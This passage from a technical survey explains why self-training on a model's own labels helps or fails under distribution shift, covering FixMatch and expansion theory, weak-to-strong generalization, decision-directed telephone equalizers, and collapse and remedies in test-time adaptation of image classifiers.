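Cai and colleagues tested the idea with FixMatch, which takes a hard label from a lightly altered image and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. On an image task whose source and target contain different subclasses of the same broad classes, FixMatch raised target accuracy from the source model's 56.7% to 72.6%. The best method that tried to make the two domains look alike reached 64.0%. On two standard benchmarks where mainly image style changes, adding FixMatch to that method gained only 0.7 and 1.6 points.

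These gains may not come only from neighbours outvoting wrong labels. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) attributes FixMatch's advantage to the features it learns. In the paper's model, supervised training correctly classifies only about half of the images that show a single characteristic feature of their class, while FixMatch correctly classifies nearly all of them.

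### Does real data expand?

Checking the assumption directly is hard because real data sets are too sparse to contain neighbours, so Wei and colleagues used an image generator, which can produce any number of images in between. They trained a classifier on ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks, and it misclassified 6.3% of the generated images. For 20% of a fresh sample, they found a misclassified image that differed by about 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The neighbourhood of the mistakes is about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes, just above the minimum of 3. This is only one set, however, and the theorem needs every smaller set to expand as well.

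Self-training with a consistency penalty then cut the error from 6.3% to 4.3%. The new classifier corrected 67% of the misclassified neighbours found earlier, and did so more often when they were closer to their original images. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, at least on generated images.

They also added the parts of the objective one at a time on real images. The table gives target accuracy in percent for four of the six shifts. The last row strengthens the consistency penalty and lets the student ignore some pseudo-labels.

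| | Digits on plain to coloured backgrounds | House numbers to handwritten digits | Artificial to real traffic signs | Handwritten digits to house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.3 | 85.4 | 77.8 | 35.8 |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 60.7 | 92.3 | 85.7 | 38.3 |
| With consistency penalty | 79.8 | 97.6 | 90.5 | 41.7 |
| Full objective | 93.8 | 98.9 | 95.4 | 46.8 |

Every model in the table was trained with weight decay, so consistency improves accuracy beyond what weight decay achieves alone. The gain is smallest in the last column, where the source model was wrong on nearly two thirds of the images and few of the mislabelled images can have had mostly correctly labelled neighbours. The results come from single runs, and each is the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so all the accuracies are somewhat inflated.

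A network can also learn a space in which neighbours share a class more often. Contrastive pretraining does this without labels, by training the network to place altered copies of the same image close together and different images far apart. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive pretraining and self-training on eight data sets. Average target accuracy was 48.9% for the source model, 57.0% with self-training, 62.4% with pretraining and 67.6% with both. Without a shift, adding self-training to pretraining raised accuracy by less than one point.

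Their explanation is that pretraining makes the first pseudo-labels good enough for self-training to build on. They show this in a linear model with one feature that predicts the class everywhere and another that does so only in the source. Let $\gamma$ be the strength of the reliable feature and $\sigma$ the spread of the misleading one in the target. Self-training from the source model reaches almost perfect accuracy if $\gamma\ge\sigma$. If $\gamma<\sigma/2$ and $\sigma\ge1$, its accuracy falls to chance, because the pseudo-labels mostly follow the misleading feature and each round makes the model rely on it more.

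Garg and colleagues also criticize the consistency theories for studying only the best possible solution and ignoring how training gets there. In their tests with a deep network, self-training could lose more than 10 points by overfitting confident wrong labels, and training on altered copies helped to prevent this. In a theoretical study of small networks, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) similarly finds that, with plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo some of the gain. Linear students on separable data, by contrast, needed long training to leave their teacher's boundary.

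### A weak teacher and a strong student

In self-training, teacher and student are usually the same kind of model. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) applies the argument to a teacher that is much simpler than its student and may leave some examples unlabelled. Its test case is classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and gives no label if the two occur equally often.

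A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by putting a large weight on each of the two words and none on the rest. It then repeats every mistake the rule makes and learns nothing about the unlabelled reviews. Lang and colleagues' student is instead a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language network that represents a review by its meaning. The rule labels a review positive whether it praises "incredible" acting or complains of "incredible" boredom. The student represents these two reviews very differently, so it cannot easily put both in the same class and does not reproduce the rule exactly.

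The theory relaxes two earlier requirements. Expansion has to hold only for the sets of examples that some possible student would get right or wrong, and the student has to agree with only most neighbours of most examples. Here the neighbours of a review are its paraphrases. The expansion measured below is the share of mislabelled reviews that the correctly labelled ones reach through paraphrases, relative to the size of the correctly labelled set. It is therefore not on the same scale as Wei and colleagues' expansion factor.

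| Reviews that the rule labels | Expansion | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicts that the student will improve on the teacher for negative reviews and not for positive ones. The student misclassified 16% of the negative and 29% of the positive reviews that had no label, far better than guessing. But the test covers only one task, and the expansion figures are probably too high because finding the set that expands least is intractable. Lang and colleagues instead trained several students on different samples and took the lowest expansion among them.

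*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the same theory to analyse filtering. Dropping more of the uncertain labels lowers the teacher's error on the rest, but the remaining labelled examples resemble the unlabelled ones less, and the labels may no longer spread from one set to the other. The confidence threshold under drift involves the same trade-off.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, applied the approach to microscope images of a rat brain. A general-purpose model (the teacher) outlined the cell nuclei, and a more specialized network (the student) trained on those outlines. They report that the student corrected some of the teacher's mistakes on 100 hand-annotated image tiles. Their pipeline also removed bad outlines by rule and created artificial overlapping nuclei, so it is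 unclear how much of the gain came from neighbouring examples. Other work simply assumes expansion, as *COSMOS* (2026) does for models that exchange only pseudo-labels.

Measuring expansion as Lang and colleagues did requires true labels, because one must know which pseudo-labels are wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove a related limit for students that fit numerical labels by a linear method. They construct two cases that have the same inputs, teacher and student and differ only in the unknown truth. The student does worse than the teacher in the first case, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against 3.25, and better in the second, with 8.25 against 11.25. No amount of unlabelled data can show which case applies, but a small number of true labels can.

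## Telephone receivers that train on their own decisions

Telephone engineers were already training receivers on the receivers' own labels in the 1960s. A short run of true labels roughly tunes the receiver, which then adjusts itself using only its own estimates of the incoming data. The engineers had an advantage over people who classify photographs, because the sender uses only a few signal levels and the receiver's designer knows what they are.

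### The equalizer and its reference

A modem sends data as a series of pulses (symbols), each at one of a few agreed levels, such as −1 and +1. The line smears each pulse into its neighbours, so every received sample mixes several symbols. An equalizer undoes the mixing with a weighted sum of recent samples,

$$z_k=\sum_n w_n\,r_{k-n}$$

where $r_k$ is the sample received at time $k$ and the $w_n$ are adjustable weights. The receiver then rounds the output $z_k$ to the nearest permitted level, which gives its decision $\hat a_k$.

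Qureshi (1985), in *Adaptive Equalization*, describes the usual procedure. The sender first transmits a training sequence that the receiver has in storage, so the true symbol $a_k$ is available. After each symbol, the weights change by

$$w_n\leftarrow w_n+\eta\,(a_k-z_k)\,r_{k-n}$$

with a small step size $\eta$. This is a gradient step on the squared error. When the real data begin, the receiver puts its decision $\hat a_k$ in place of $a_k$ and carries on. Engineers call this decision-directed adaptation. It is self-training with hard labels and squared loss, except that the model takes one small step per example instead of retraining on a batch.

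Without the rounding, the output $z_k$ would be its own reference, so the bracket would be $z_k-z_k=0$ and the weights would not change however far the line had drifted. The same happened in the two-point example, where the soft-label students copied their teacher. The receiver also needs no explicit limit on its weights, because the squared loss keeps them from being scaled up, as it did for the rotating clusters.

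Suppose the line adds half of the previous symbol to each new one, and the equalizer has two weights that start at $(1,0)$, which applies no correction. The best two weights are about $(0.95,-0.38)$, so the second weight should fall. The sender transmits −1, −1, +1. The last two received samples are −1.5 and 0.5, the output is 0.5, and the decision is +1, which is right. With $\eta=0.1$, the second weight changes by $0.1\times0.5\times(-1.5)=-0.075$. If noise lowers the last sample to −0.1, the output is −0.1 and the decision is −1, which is wrong.

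| Reference | Change in second weight, output 0.5 | Change in second weight, output −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True symbol | −0.075 | −0.165 |
| Receiver's decision | −0.075 | +0.135 |
| Unrounded output | 0 | 0 |

A right decision gives the same update that the true symbol would have given. In this example, the wrong decision moves the weight in the opposite direction and nearly twice as far, so the receiver needs about two right decisions to make up for each wrong one.

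With small steps, the updates from correct decisions outweigh those from wrong ones, but the receiver adapts more slowly. Qureshi notes that a larger step tracks a changing line faster but adds error in proportion to the step size, the number of weights and the noise. Engineers therefore use a large step during training and a smaller one afterwards.

*Techniques for Adaptive Equalization of Digital Communication Systems* (Lucky, 1966) extends this averaging. Lucky's equalizer counts how often the sign of the error agrees with the sign of a neighbouring decision, and it moves a weight by a small fixed amount only when the count reaches a limit. In his worked example, an adjustment takes as few as 85 symbols when the weight is badly off and about 7,200 when it is right. Because each adjustment draws on many symbols, the equalizer can tolerate some wrong decisions as long as a large majority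 are correct. Lucky reports that it works well with about one decision in ten wrong.

### Wrong settings that look right

A receiver can also settle into a state where its outputs are close to permitted levels but many of its decisions are wrong. Suppose a signal has four levels, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the line changes only its strength. With an overall gain of $c$, a symbol $a$ comes out as $ca$. If $c$ starts between 2/3 and 2, every output rounds to the right level and the updates bring $c$ to 1. If it starts below 2/3, the outputs for ±3 are smaller than 2 in magnitude and round to ±1. The updates then settle around $c=0.4$, where the receiver produces ±0.4 and ±1.2, rounds them all to ±1, and permanently gets half the symbols wrong.

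When the only symbols are −1 and +1, training moves any positive starting gain to 1 and any negative starting gain to −1. At a gain of −1, every decision is wrong, but the error signal is zero. Engineers avoid this problem by encoding the data in the changes between symbols, which a reversed sign does not affect.

Lucky saw the same difference in the laboratory. With two levels, the equalizer eventually recovered from every disturbance he tried, although it sometimes took a minute. With 8 or 16 levels, it could lock into false stable states. In one, an 8-level signal appeared to have 16 levels. He stressed that this never happened in normal operation, when the equalizer started from a good setting and only had to track changes in the line.

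Mazo (1980), in *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence*, considered receivers that must start on their own decisions because a training sequence is impractical. He noted that these decisions may be so unreliable that the weights are not certain to converge to their correct settings. Papadias and Slock, in *On the Decision-Directed Equalization of Constant Modulus Signals*, cite Mazo's analysis to explain that, with multilevel signals, closed barriers surround the wrong minima of the cost function, so a receiver in one of them has great difficulty getting out. They compare hard decisions with Sato's older method, which pulls every output towards one fixed positive or negative value. In a four-level case where the combined response of line and equalizer has two equal terms, hard decisions have five stationary points and Sato's method has one. Sato's cruder target can therefore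 work better at the start, when most of the finer decisions are wrong.

Papadias and Slock also argue that hard decisions can recover from a bad start if all the symbols have the same amplitude. They show this in a simulation with four symbols that differ only in phase. Their theoretical argument is narrower. It assumes no noise, an infinitely long equalizer and a continuous range of phases, and it covers only one family of stationary points.

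Filtering out uncertain outputs may not free a stuck receiver. At $c=0.4$ in the four-level example, the small outputs lie 0.6 from the nearest level, while the large ones, which are decided wrongly, lie only 0.2 away. A filter that keeps outputs within 0.5 of a level would discard the right decisions, keep the wrong ones and lower the gain further. The patent *Technique for decision-directed equalizer train/retrain* instead describes skipping updates for outputs in a "null zone", which contains points of the false state but none of the true levels. In our example, with a null zone from 1.1 to 2.2, only the small outputs would update the gain, raising it until the large ones passed 2.2 and rounded to 3. But the designer has to work out beforehand where the outputs lie in the false state.

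### Runaway

A receiver can also use its decisions to estimate how often the sender uses each symbol. Davisson and Schwartz (1970) studied this case in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors* and called its failure a runaway, in which a series of errors worsens the estimate, which then causes more errors.

Kazakos (1974), in *Optimal Design of an Unsupervised Adaptive Classifier with Unknown Priors*, sets the scheme out in formulas. Let $p$ be the share of past decisions that were +1, and let $f_+(x)$ and $f_-(x)$ be the known densities of the received value for each symbol. The receiver decides +1 when

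$$p\,f_+(x)\ \ge\ (1-p)\,f_-(x)$$

and then updates $p$. If $p$ falls by chance, the receiver demands stronger evidence for +1, decides +1 less often, and $p$ may fall again.

That depends on how much the two densities overlap. In the table, both symbols are equally common, and the received values form bell curves of variance 1 around two opposite centres. If the estimate for either symbol is below the value in the last column, it keeps falling towards zero on average.

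| Centres | Error of the best receiver | Runaway begins below |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 31% | 50% |
| ±0.7 | 24% | about 9% |
| ±1 | 16% | about 0.013% |

This fits the general results of Davisson and Schwartz, who prove that a runaway always has a positive probability and becomes certain below a critical signal-to-noise ratio. At moderate ratios it is quite unlikely. A runaway is most likely early on, when each decision shifts the estimate most.

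Kazakos corrects the scheme while keeping hard decisions. Suppose the estimate $p$ in the first row of the table has fallen to 40%. The receiver now decides +1 about 36% of the time, so the original scheme lowers $p$ further. But if the true share were 40%, this receiver would decide +1 only about 32% of the time. The observed 36% is evidence that the true share is above 40%, so Kazakos's update raises $p$. The comparison requires knowing the two densities, and the proof of convergence also requires known bounds that keep the true share away from 0 and 1.

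### Soft decisions from a model of the signal

So far, rounding has been what makes the receiver move. Nowlan and Hinton (1993), in *A Soft Decision-Directed LMS Algorithm for Blind Equalization*, found a soft reference that works better on badly distorted lines. They assume that the outputs of a good equalizer for a two-level signal form two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, with the same variance $v$. Adjusting the weights to make the observed outputs as likely as possible under this model gives the usual update with a new reference,

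$$\tanh(z_k/v)$$

which is the average of the two levels, weighted by their probabilities given the output. As $v$ approaches zero, it becomes the hard decision.

Hard decisions, like hard labels in the image experiments, have their largest effect where they are least reliable. The soft reference makes only a small change when the output is near 0. In the earlier example, with $v=0.25$, the soft reference changes the second weight by −0.070 when the decision is right, and the hard decision changes it by −0.075. When the decision is wrong, the changes are +0.042 and +0.135. The soft reference therefore keeps most of the useful change and less than a third of the harmful one.

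Although this reference is soft, it does not train the receiver to reproduce its own output. An output of 0.5 gives a 98% probability that the symbol was +1, which makes the reference 0.96, so training pushes the output up. Unlike the soft labels of the copying students, the reference is a value on the signal's own scale, and it matches the output only near −1 and +1, or at exactly 0, where the receiver has no information about the symbol.

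The knowledge that there are two levels, and where they lie, comes from outside the receiver's output. Rounding is the simplest way to use this knowledge, and the mixture model is another. Hard pseudo-labels in a classifier add a similar but weaker assumption, that each example belongs wholly to one class. The receiver still has to estimate which level the sender used for each symbol from the equalizer's current output, so the method works only if enough of the initial outputs are closer to the correct level.

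How often a receiver's decisions must be correct for it to train on them depends on the reference signal. Nowlan and Hinton simulated 50 two-level channels with different distortion and noise. Each equalizer started with no correction and made 1,000 updates.

| Highest starting error rate at which the receiver | Hard decisions | Soft decisions |
|---|---|---|
| still improves | 16–18% | 32–35% |
| halves its errors | 10–12% | 20–23% |

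Below about 5%, the two methods perform alike. Nowlan and Hinton chose the best step size for each channel using the true errors, so these figures are a best case for both methods. The limits may also partly reflect the short runs. Lucky's two-level equalizer sometimes needed a minute, or 144,000 symbols at 2,400 symbols per second, to recover.

The soft method needs a sensible value of $v$. If $v$ is 1 or more, the reference is always closer to zero than the output, so the updates shrink every output towards zero. Nowlan and Hinton therefore estimate $v$ during training, from the distance between the outputs and the two levels, and report that this improves convergence. As the equalizer improves, $v$ falls and the references become harder. Takahashi's annealing schedule also moves from soft labels to hard ones, but the user fixes its pace in advance.

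### How much drift these receivers follow

Telephone lines are a mild test of tracking because they change little. Lucky compared decision-directed adaptation with an equalizer that had trained on test pulses and then stayed fixed, on lines looped from New Jersey to Boston and to Chicago. Adaptation cut the error rate by a factor of about 10 on average. The gain came mainly from more precise settings rather than from tracking the line, since the error rate hardly changed when he switched adaptation off after a few seconds. The settings were more precise because the receiver could learn from 2,400 data symbols per second instead of 100 test pulses. Only the three central weights varied measurably, by about 1%.

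Radio and underwater channels change much faster. Labat, Macchi and Laot (1998), in *Adaptive Decision Feedback Equalization*, found that a conventional trained equalizer could not cope with rapid changes in underwater signals. Their receiver uses its own decisions only while they are reliable. It starts with methods that rely on general statistics of the signal, such as the lack of correlation between successive symbols. It switches to decisions when the average squared gap between outputs and decisions falls below a threshold, set so that fewer than about 2% of the bits are wrong. If the channel changes suddenly and the gap grows, it switches back.

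The gap is convenient because it can be measured without the true symbols, but it can be misleadingly small. In the four-level example it is too small at the false setting, and for a two-level signal with a reversed sign it is zero. *When Has a Decision-Directed Equalizer Converged?* (1989) proposes a different check for equalizers that get stuck at wrong settings for long periods. If the sender's symbols are random, correct decisions must be uncorrelated too, so correlation between successive decisions is a sign of a wrong setting.

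## Image classifiers that adapt while in use: when sharpening causes collapse

In test-time adaptation, a classifier already in use predicts labels for a batch of images, then updates itself on the same images, without their true labels, before the next batch arrives. It can do this by pushing each prediction towards certainty, much as a telephone receiver pushes its outputs towards the nearest signal level. The classifier has no equivalent of those levels, which the receiver's designer knows.

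*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known version. It has no separate teacher. After each batch, it takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. It changes less than 1% of the parameters, the scales and shifts in the normalization layers, and recomputes those layers' means and spreads on each batch. On ImageNet-C, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes with added noise, blur, bad weather or digital damage, recomputing the means and spreads alone gave an error of 49.9%, and Tent lowered it to 44.0%. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

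### The push away from the boundary

For two classes, let $s$ be the score and $p=\sigma(s)$ the probability of class $+1$. The entropy is $H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}=-s$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $s$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,p(1-p)$$

Gradient descent moves the score the opposite way, by an amount proportional to $s\,p(1-p)$, so positive scores rise and negative scores fall. The formula does not depend on the true class, so a positive example with a score of $-0.5$ moves away from the boundary as fast as a correctly classified one with a score of 0.5. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) concludes more generally that entropy cannot distinguish two equally confident models that give opposite labels.

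When a soft-label student is initialized as a copy of its teacher, its gradient is zero. Entropy minimization starts from the same loss value, but it also differentiates through the label, so its whole initial gradient comes from moving the label towards certainty.

Training on hard labels with the log loss pushes every example in the same direction as entropy minimization, but with different strengths. The hard-label push is strongest at the boundary, where the entropy push is zero. The entropy push peaks at a score of about 1.5 (82% confidence) and then fades. In the sliding example from the margin theorem, the classes sit at $-0.5$ and $1.5$ after one shift, and the boundary at 0 should move right.

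| | Push on the negative class | Push on the positive class | Average push on the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, log loss | −0.38 | +0.18 | −0.10 (boundary moves right) |
| Entropy minimization | −0.12 | +0.22 | +0.05 (boundary moves left) |

With one step per batch, entropy minimization moves the boundary towards the class that is too close to it. The next shift takes that class to 0, where the model labels it positive. Both classes then push the offset up, and the model gives every example the same label from then on. One hard-label step per batch would also fall behind eventually, but it moves the boundary the right way. Entropy minimization moves it the right way too if the model starts out more confident. With weight 4 instead of 1, the scores are $-2$ and 6, and the nearer class has more effect on the offset.

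Because all examples share the model's parameters, an update on one also changes the model's outputs for the others. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) derives when this is harmful in a linear model. An update on one example brings the two classes closer together if the model predicts one class but the example's features lie on the other class's side along the line joining the class means.

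### From a slight excess to a single class

Wang and colleagues noted that a model can minimize the entropy of its prediction for a single image by giving all the probability to the top class. They expected that sharing parameters across a batch would prevent this, but a single shared offset can give every image in the batch the same label.

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, show this with two equally common clusters on a line, centred at $-1$ and $1$ with variance 1. The classifier starts with the best possible boundary and there is no shift, yet the boundary with the lowest entropy gives every input the same label. The table shows gradient descent on the offset alone for these clusters, with large batches, a learning rate of 1, and a starting offset of 0.2 instead of the correct 0.

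| Steps | Offset | Share labelled positive | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 52% | 16% |
| about 80 | 1 | 62% | 19% |
| about 110 | 2 | 74% | 26% |
| about 150 | 4 | 92% | 42% |
| about 185 | 6 | 99% | 49% |

The collapse feeds on itself as follows.

1. The offset is slightly too high, so slightly more examples have positive scores than negative ones.
2. The positive scores push the offset up more than the negative scores push it down.
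3. Some negative examples near the boundary now get positive scores, and they change from pulling the offset down to pushing it up.
4. The imbalance grows until almost nothing is left to pull the offset down.

The error barely changes in the first 80 steps, so someone checking accuracy early would notice little.

Whether a small excess grows depends on where the data lie. When the clusters are broad compared with the band of uncertain scores, entropy minimization moves the boundary towards sparser data. The two clusters above overlap so much that their combined density has a single flat peak in the middle, so the boundary keeps moving away from the middle in whichever direction it first shifts. With centres at $-2$ and $2$, the density dips between the clusters, and the boundary returns to that dip unless something first pushes it past the centre of a cluster, where the error is already about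 25%. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) finds a corresponding problem in medical images, where a shift can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins and entropy minimization then reinforces the wrong grouping.

Kumar and colleagues' exact-recovery theorem for moving Gaussian clusters covers this loss, because entropy falls steadily as the size of the score grows. Sharpening tracks the clusters perfectly in that setting because the model has no offset and the classes are equally common, so any boundary labels half the data positive and the model cannot put everything in one class. Without those conditions, the same update can reinforce its own errors. A similar runaway occurs in receivers that estimate how often each symbol appears.

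With many classes, entropy minimization raises each image's top class most. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, studied models that classify an image by comparing its features with a text description of each class. Noise and blur make the features of different images more alike, and if they all lie close enough to one direction, every image has the same top class. From then on, the average probability of that class is at least

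$$e^{-L}$$

where $L$ is the average entropy of the batch. Lowering $L$ to 0.1 therefore forces at least 90% of the probability onto one class. Tent collapsed on six of the seven models they tested on CIFAR-10-C, a damaged version of CIFAR-10. On the kinds of damage where it did, it gave between 61% and 96% of the images the same label on average, when the correct share was 10%.

A classifier can collapse even with hard labels and slow updates. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed a classifier that estimates the centres of two Gaussian clusters from its own labels, moving each estimate a little at every step. If a constant share $\epsilon$ of the examples labelled negative are really positive, the estimated negative centre settles a share $\epsilon$ of the way from the true negative centre to the positive one. It moves further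 only if the error rate keeps rising. The update rate affects only how fast it moves. In their simulation, the true centres were at 0 and 2 and the update rate was 5% per step. When they flipped a tenth of the correct positive labels to negative, the error rate kept rising and the negative cluster grew until it covered all the data. Without the flipped labels, the classifier stayed accurate.

### Streams long enough to show collapse

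A few hundred thousand images may be too few to reveal a slow collapse. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) therefore built streams of 7.5 million images, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two kinds of damage, and one fades out over the stream as the other grows. They adjusted the mixture so that a network that does not adapt stays at about 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy. At each level they ran nine streams, one for each combination of three speeds and three orderings of the damage types.

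The RDumb method minimizes entropy and returns the model to its source weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed normalization only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA (averaged teacher) | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (entropy minimization with filters) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
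| EATA (ETA with a pull towards the source weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent does worse than the normalization step it builds on, so the harm comes entirely from its gradient updates. ETA had shown no sign of collapse on an earlier stream a tenth as long. Resets work well because ETA's accuracy on a new corruption type peaks after only about 200 steps and then falls more slowly than it rose. The reset interval matters little, since accuracy on held-out corruption types stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps.

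RDumb beat EATA on seven of nine network architectures on the medium streams, but on the hard streams EATA won on four. Collapse also depends on the network and the settings. Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images without a collapse. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), however, Sójka, Masana and colleagues found that Tent's accuracy fell to 20.1% after 20 passes through the same kinds of damage, compared with 56.5% for the source model.

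### Why sharpening helps before it hurts

Most of the early gains remain when Tent adapts only to images that the model misclassifies. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed all the images that the model already classified correctly, 45% of the total, from the data that Tent adapted to. Accuracy on other images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points with all the images. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses.

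Adaptation changes the arrangement of the features the network computes. Over 50,000 steps, images formed tighter clusters in more than 98% of the tests, both while accuracy rose and while it fell. While accuracy rose, the clusters stayed near the average features of the training classes. Later they drifted away, and accuracy fell most where they drifted furthest (a correlation of −0.79). The clustering depends little on whether the individual labels are right, but Tent doesn't change the network's final layer, so a cluster that moves too far ends up where that layer assigns a different class.

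Press and colleagues reproduced the same rise and fall in two dimensions, using a normalization layer followed by a linear classifier with no offset. With moderate noise across the direction that separates the classes, Tent finds the right direction and stays there. When the variance of that noise is about six times as large, Tent passes through the right direction and continues towards the noisy one, because widely spread points have large scores and therefore low entropy. The same failure occurred in the rotating-cluster example where the largest variance had nothing to do with the classes. The model's weights also grow, but noticeably only after accuracy has collapsed, so their size can't be used to detect the collapse early. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists two shortcuts by which a model can lower its entropy, inflating its scores and steering all of them towards one dominant class.

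### Remedies that limit how the model moves

Several remedies act as regularization by restricting which updates the model makes, or how quickly, without supplying new evidence about the classes. Tent does this by updating only a few parameters, but the CCC results show that this is not enough to prevent collapse.

Confidence thresholds fail for a similar reason. As a model collapses, its wrong predictions become confident and pass the threshold. ETA collapsed even though it skips images with uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble the running average. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) combines a threshold with updates that seek flat regions of the loss, where a noisy step does less harm. Its extension, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), also penalizes uneven use of the classes.

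Pulling the weights back towards the source model is more effective, as EATA's results show, but the strength of the pull is hard to set. With a vision transformer (another kind of image network), EATA reached 38.5% accuracy on the medium streams, below the unchanged model's 42.0%. Strengthening the pull lowered accuracy to 27.8% and then 16.5%. Hoang and colleagues compared two ways of staying close to the source over 20 passes through the same kinds of damage. The table gives average error.

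| | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Penalty on distance from the source weights | 42.0% | 92.9% |
| Penalty on distance from the source predictions | 25.4% | 68.1% |

Small changes to many weights can alter the predictions a great deal, so keeping the weights close does not keep the predictions close.

CoTTA and many later methods train on soft labels from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. At each step the teacher keeps a share $\beta$ of its old weights and takes the rest from the student. After $n$ steps, the source weights make up $\beta^n$ of the teacher. With the usual $\beta = 0.999$, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The averaging smooths the labels, but the student's mistakes still change the teacher's weights and so affect later labels.

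Sójka and colleagues compared this teacher with one whose weights never change. Both teachers recompute their normalization on each batch. The teacher receives altered copies of the images when the student matches soft labels, and both networks receive them when the student matches features. The student can therefore learn even from a frozen copy of itself.

| Training loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
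|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Match the teacher's soft labels, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Match the teacher's soft labels, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Match features of altered copies, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Match features of altered copies, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

On a single pass, the averaged and frozen teachers perform almost equally well, which explains why averaged teachers looked safe on short benchmarks. Slower averaging delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With $\beta=0.9999$, CoTTA beat the frozen teacher over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100.

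### Remedies that bring in outside information

A frozen teacher keeps the weights it learned from true labels, so the stream cannot corrupt it, but it also cannot improve. Replacing CoTTA's averaged teacher with a frozen one cut accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% on 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, where the averaged teacher happened not to collapse. Resets instead return the model to its source weights, discarding everything it has learned since.

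Class-balance terms use knowledge of how common each class is. The simplest version adds a reward for spreading the batch's average prediction over many classes. Kang and Guo point out that this is too weak once all the predictions in a batch look alike, because the gain from a more even average exactly cancels the cost of making each prediction less certain. They therefore also pull the average prediction $\bar p$ towards a reference distribution $\pi$. Their loss is equivalent to

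$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\Vert\,\pi)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $p_i$ is the prediction for image $i$, and KL is a measure of how far one distribution is from another. When all the predictions are identical and $\lambda$ is below 1, every minimum puts all the probability on one class. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the only minimum gives every class some probability.

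CAMA estimates the class shares $\pi$ from the first few batches, before any update. It uses only the model's ranking of the classes for each image, then evens out the shares. On CIFAR-10-C it reached 79.5% accuracy, against 62.0% for Tent and 61.2% for the unchanged model. The true class shares would have given 79.6%. Using the model's own average prediction as the reference gave 68.0%, because that average already contains the bias. Removing the term that rewards confident, varied predictions cut accuracy to 65.4%, so balance alone is not enough.

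How well a class-balance term works depends on how closely the class shares it assumes match the data. If 20% of a batch is positive and the term forces the model to label half of it positive, at least 30 images in every 100 get the wrong label. These benchmarks have even class shares, which suits a method that evens out its reference. On streams where images of the same class arrive together, CAMA also needs a memory of earlier images.

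Bar and colleagues instead try to keep the model as confident as it was on the source data. They record the distribution of its entropies on that data and adapt the model until its entropies on new data match. In their two-cluster example, this leaves the boundary in place when nothing has shifted and recovers the original accuracy when both clusters move by 1. The method assumes that the new data are about as easy to classify as the source data. If noise makes the classes overlap more, matching the old entropies would make the model overconfident.

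### What works on long streams now

The best recent results on CCC come from combining a pull towards the source model with resets only when needed. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measure how concentrated a batch's average prediction is on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its own running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and they reset more layers when the excess is larger. On a hard stream, the correlation between concentration and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88, so concentration gives an early warning that the weights do not. They also pull important weights back towards their average over earlier parts of the stream. The table gives their accuracy figures for the same type of network as in the 2023 test. ROID is an entropy-based method that continually mixes the source weights into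 the current ones.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
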